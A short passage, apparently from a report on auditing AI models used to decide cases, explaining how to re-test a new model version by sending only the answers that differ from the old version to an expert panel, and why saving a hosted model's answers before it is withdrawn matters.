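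An auditor can re-test efficiently by running the old and new versions on the same cases and sending the panel only those where the answers differ. If they differ on 12 of 300 cases, the experts read only those 12. The total score alone could mislead, because a new version that corrects six errors and makes six new ones has the same accuracy, but six people who would have won now lose. If the versions agree on all 300, the rate of changed answers is probably below 1 per cent, at least for cases like those in the sample. Where the versions agree, any mistakes the old one made remain, so the auditor should add some new cases each time.

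This comparison requires the old model to be available. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro, one of the judges Suttle and Lillis had used, before their follow-up experiment, so they had to repeat the original trials on its successor. An operator that relies on a hosted model should therefore run the full set of test cases and save the answers while the model is still available.
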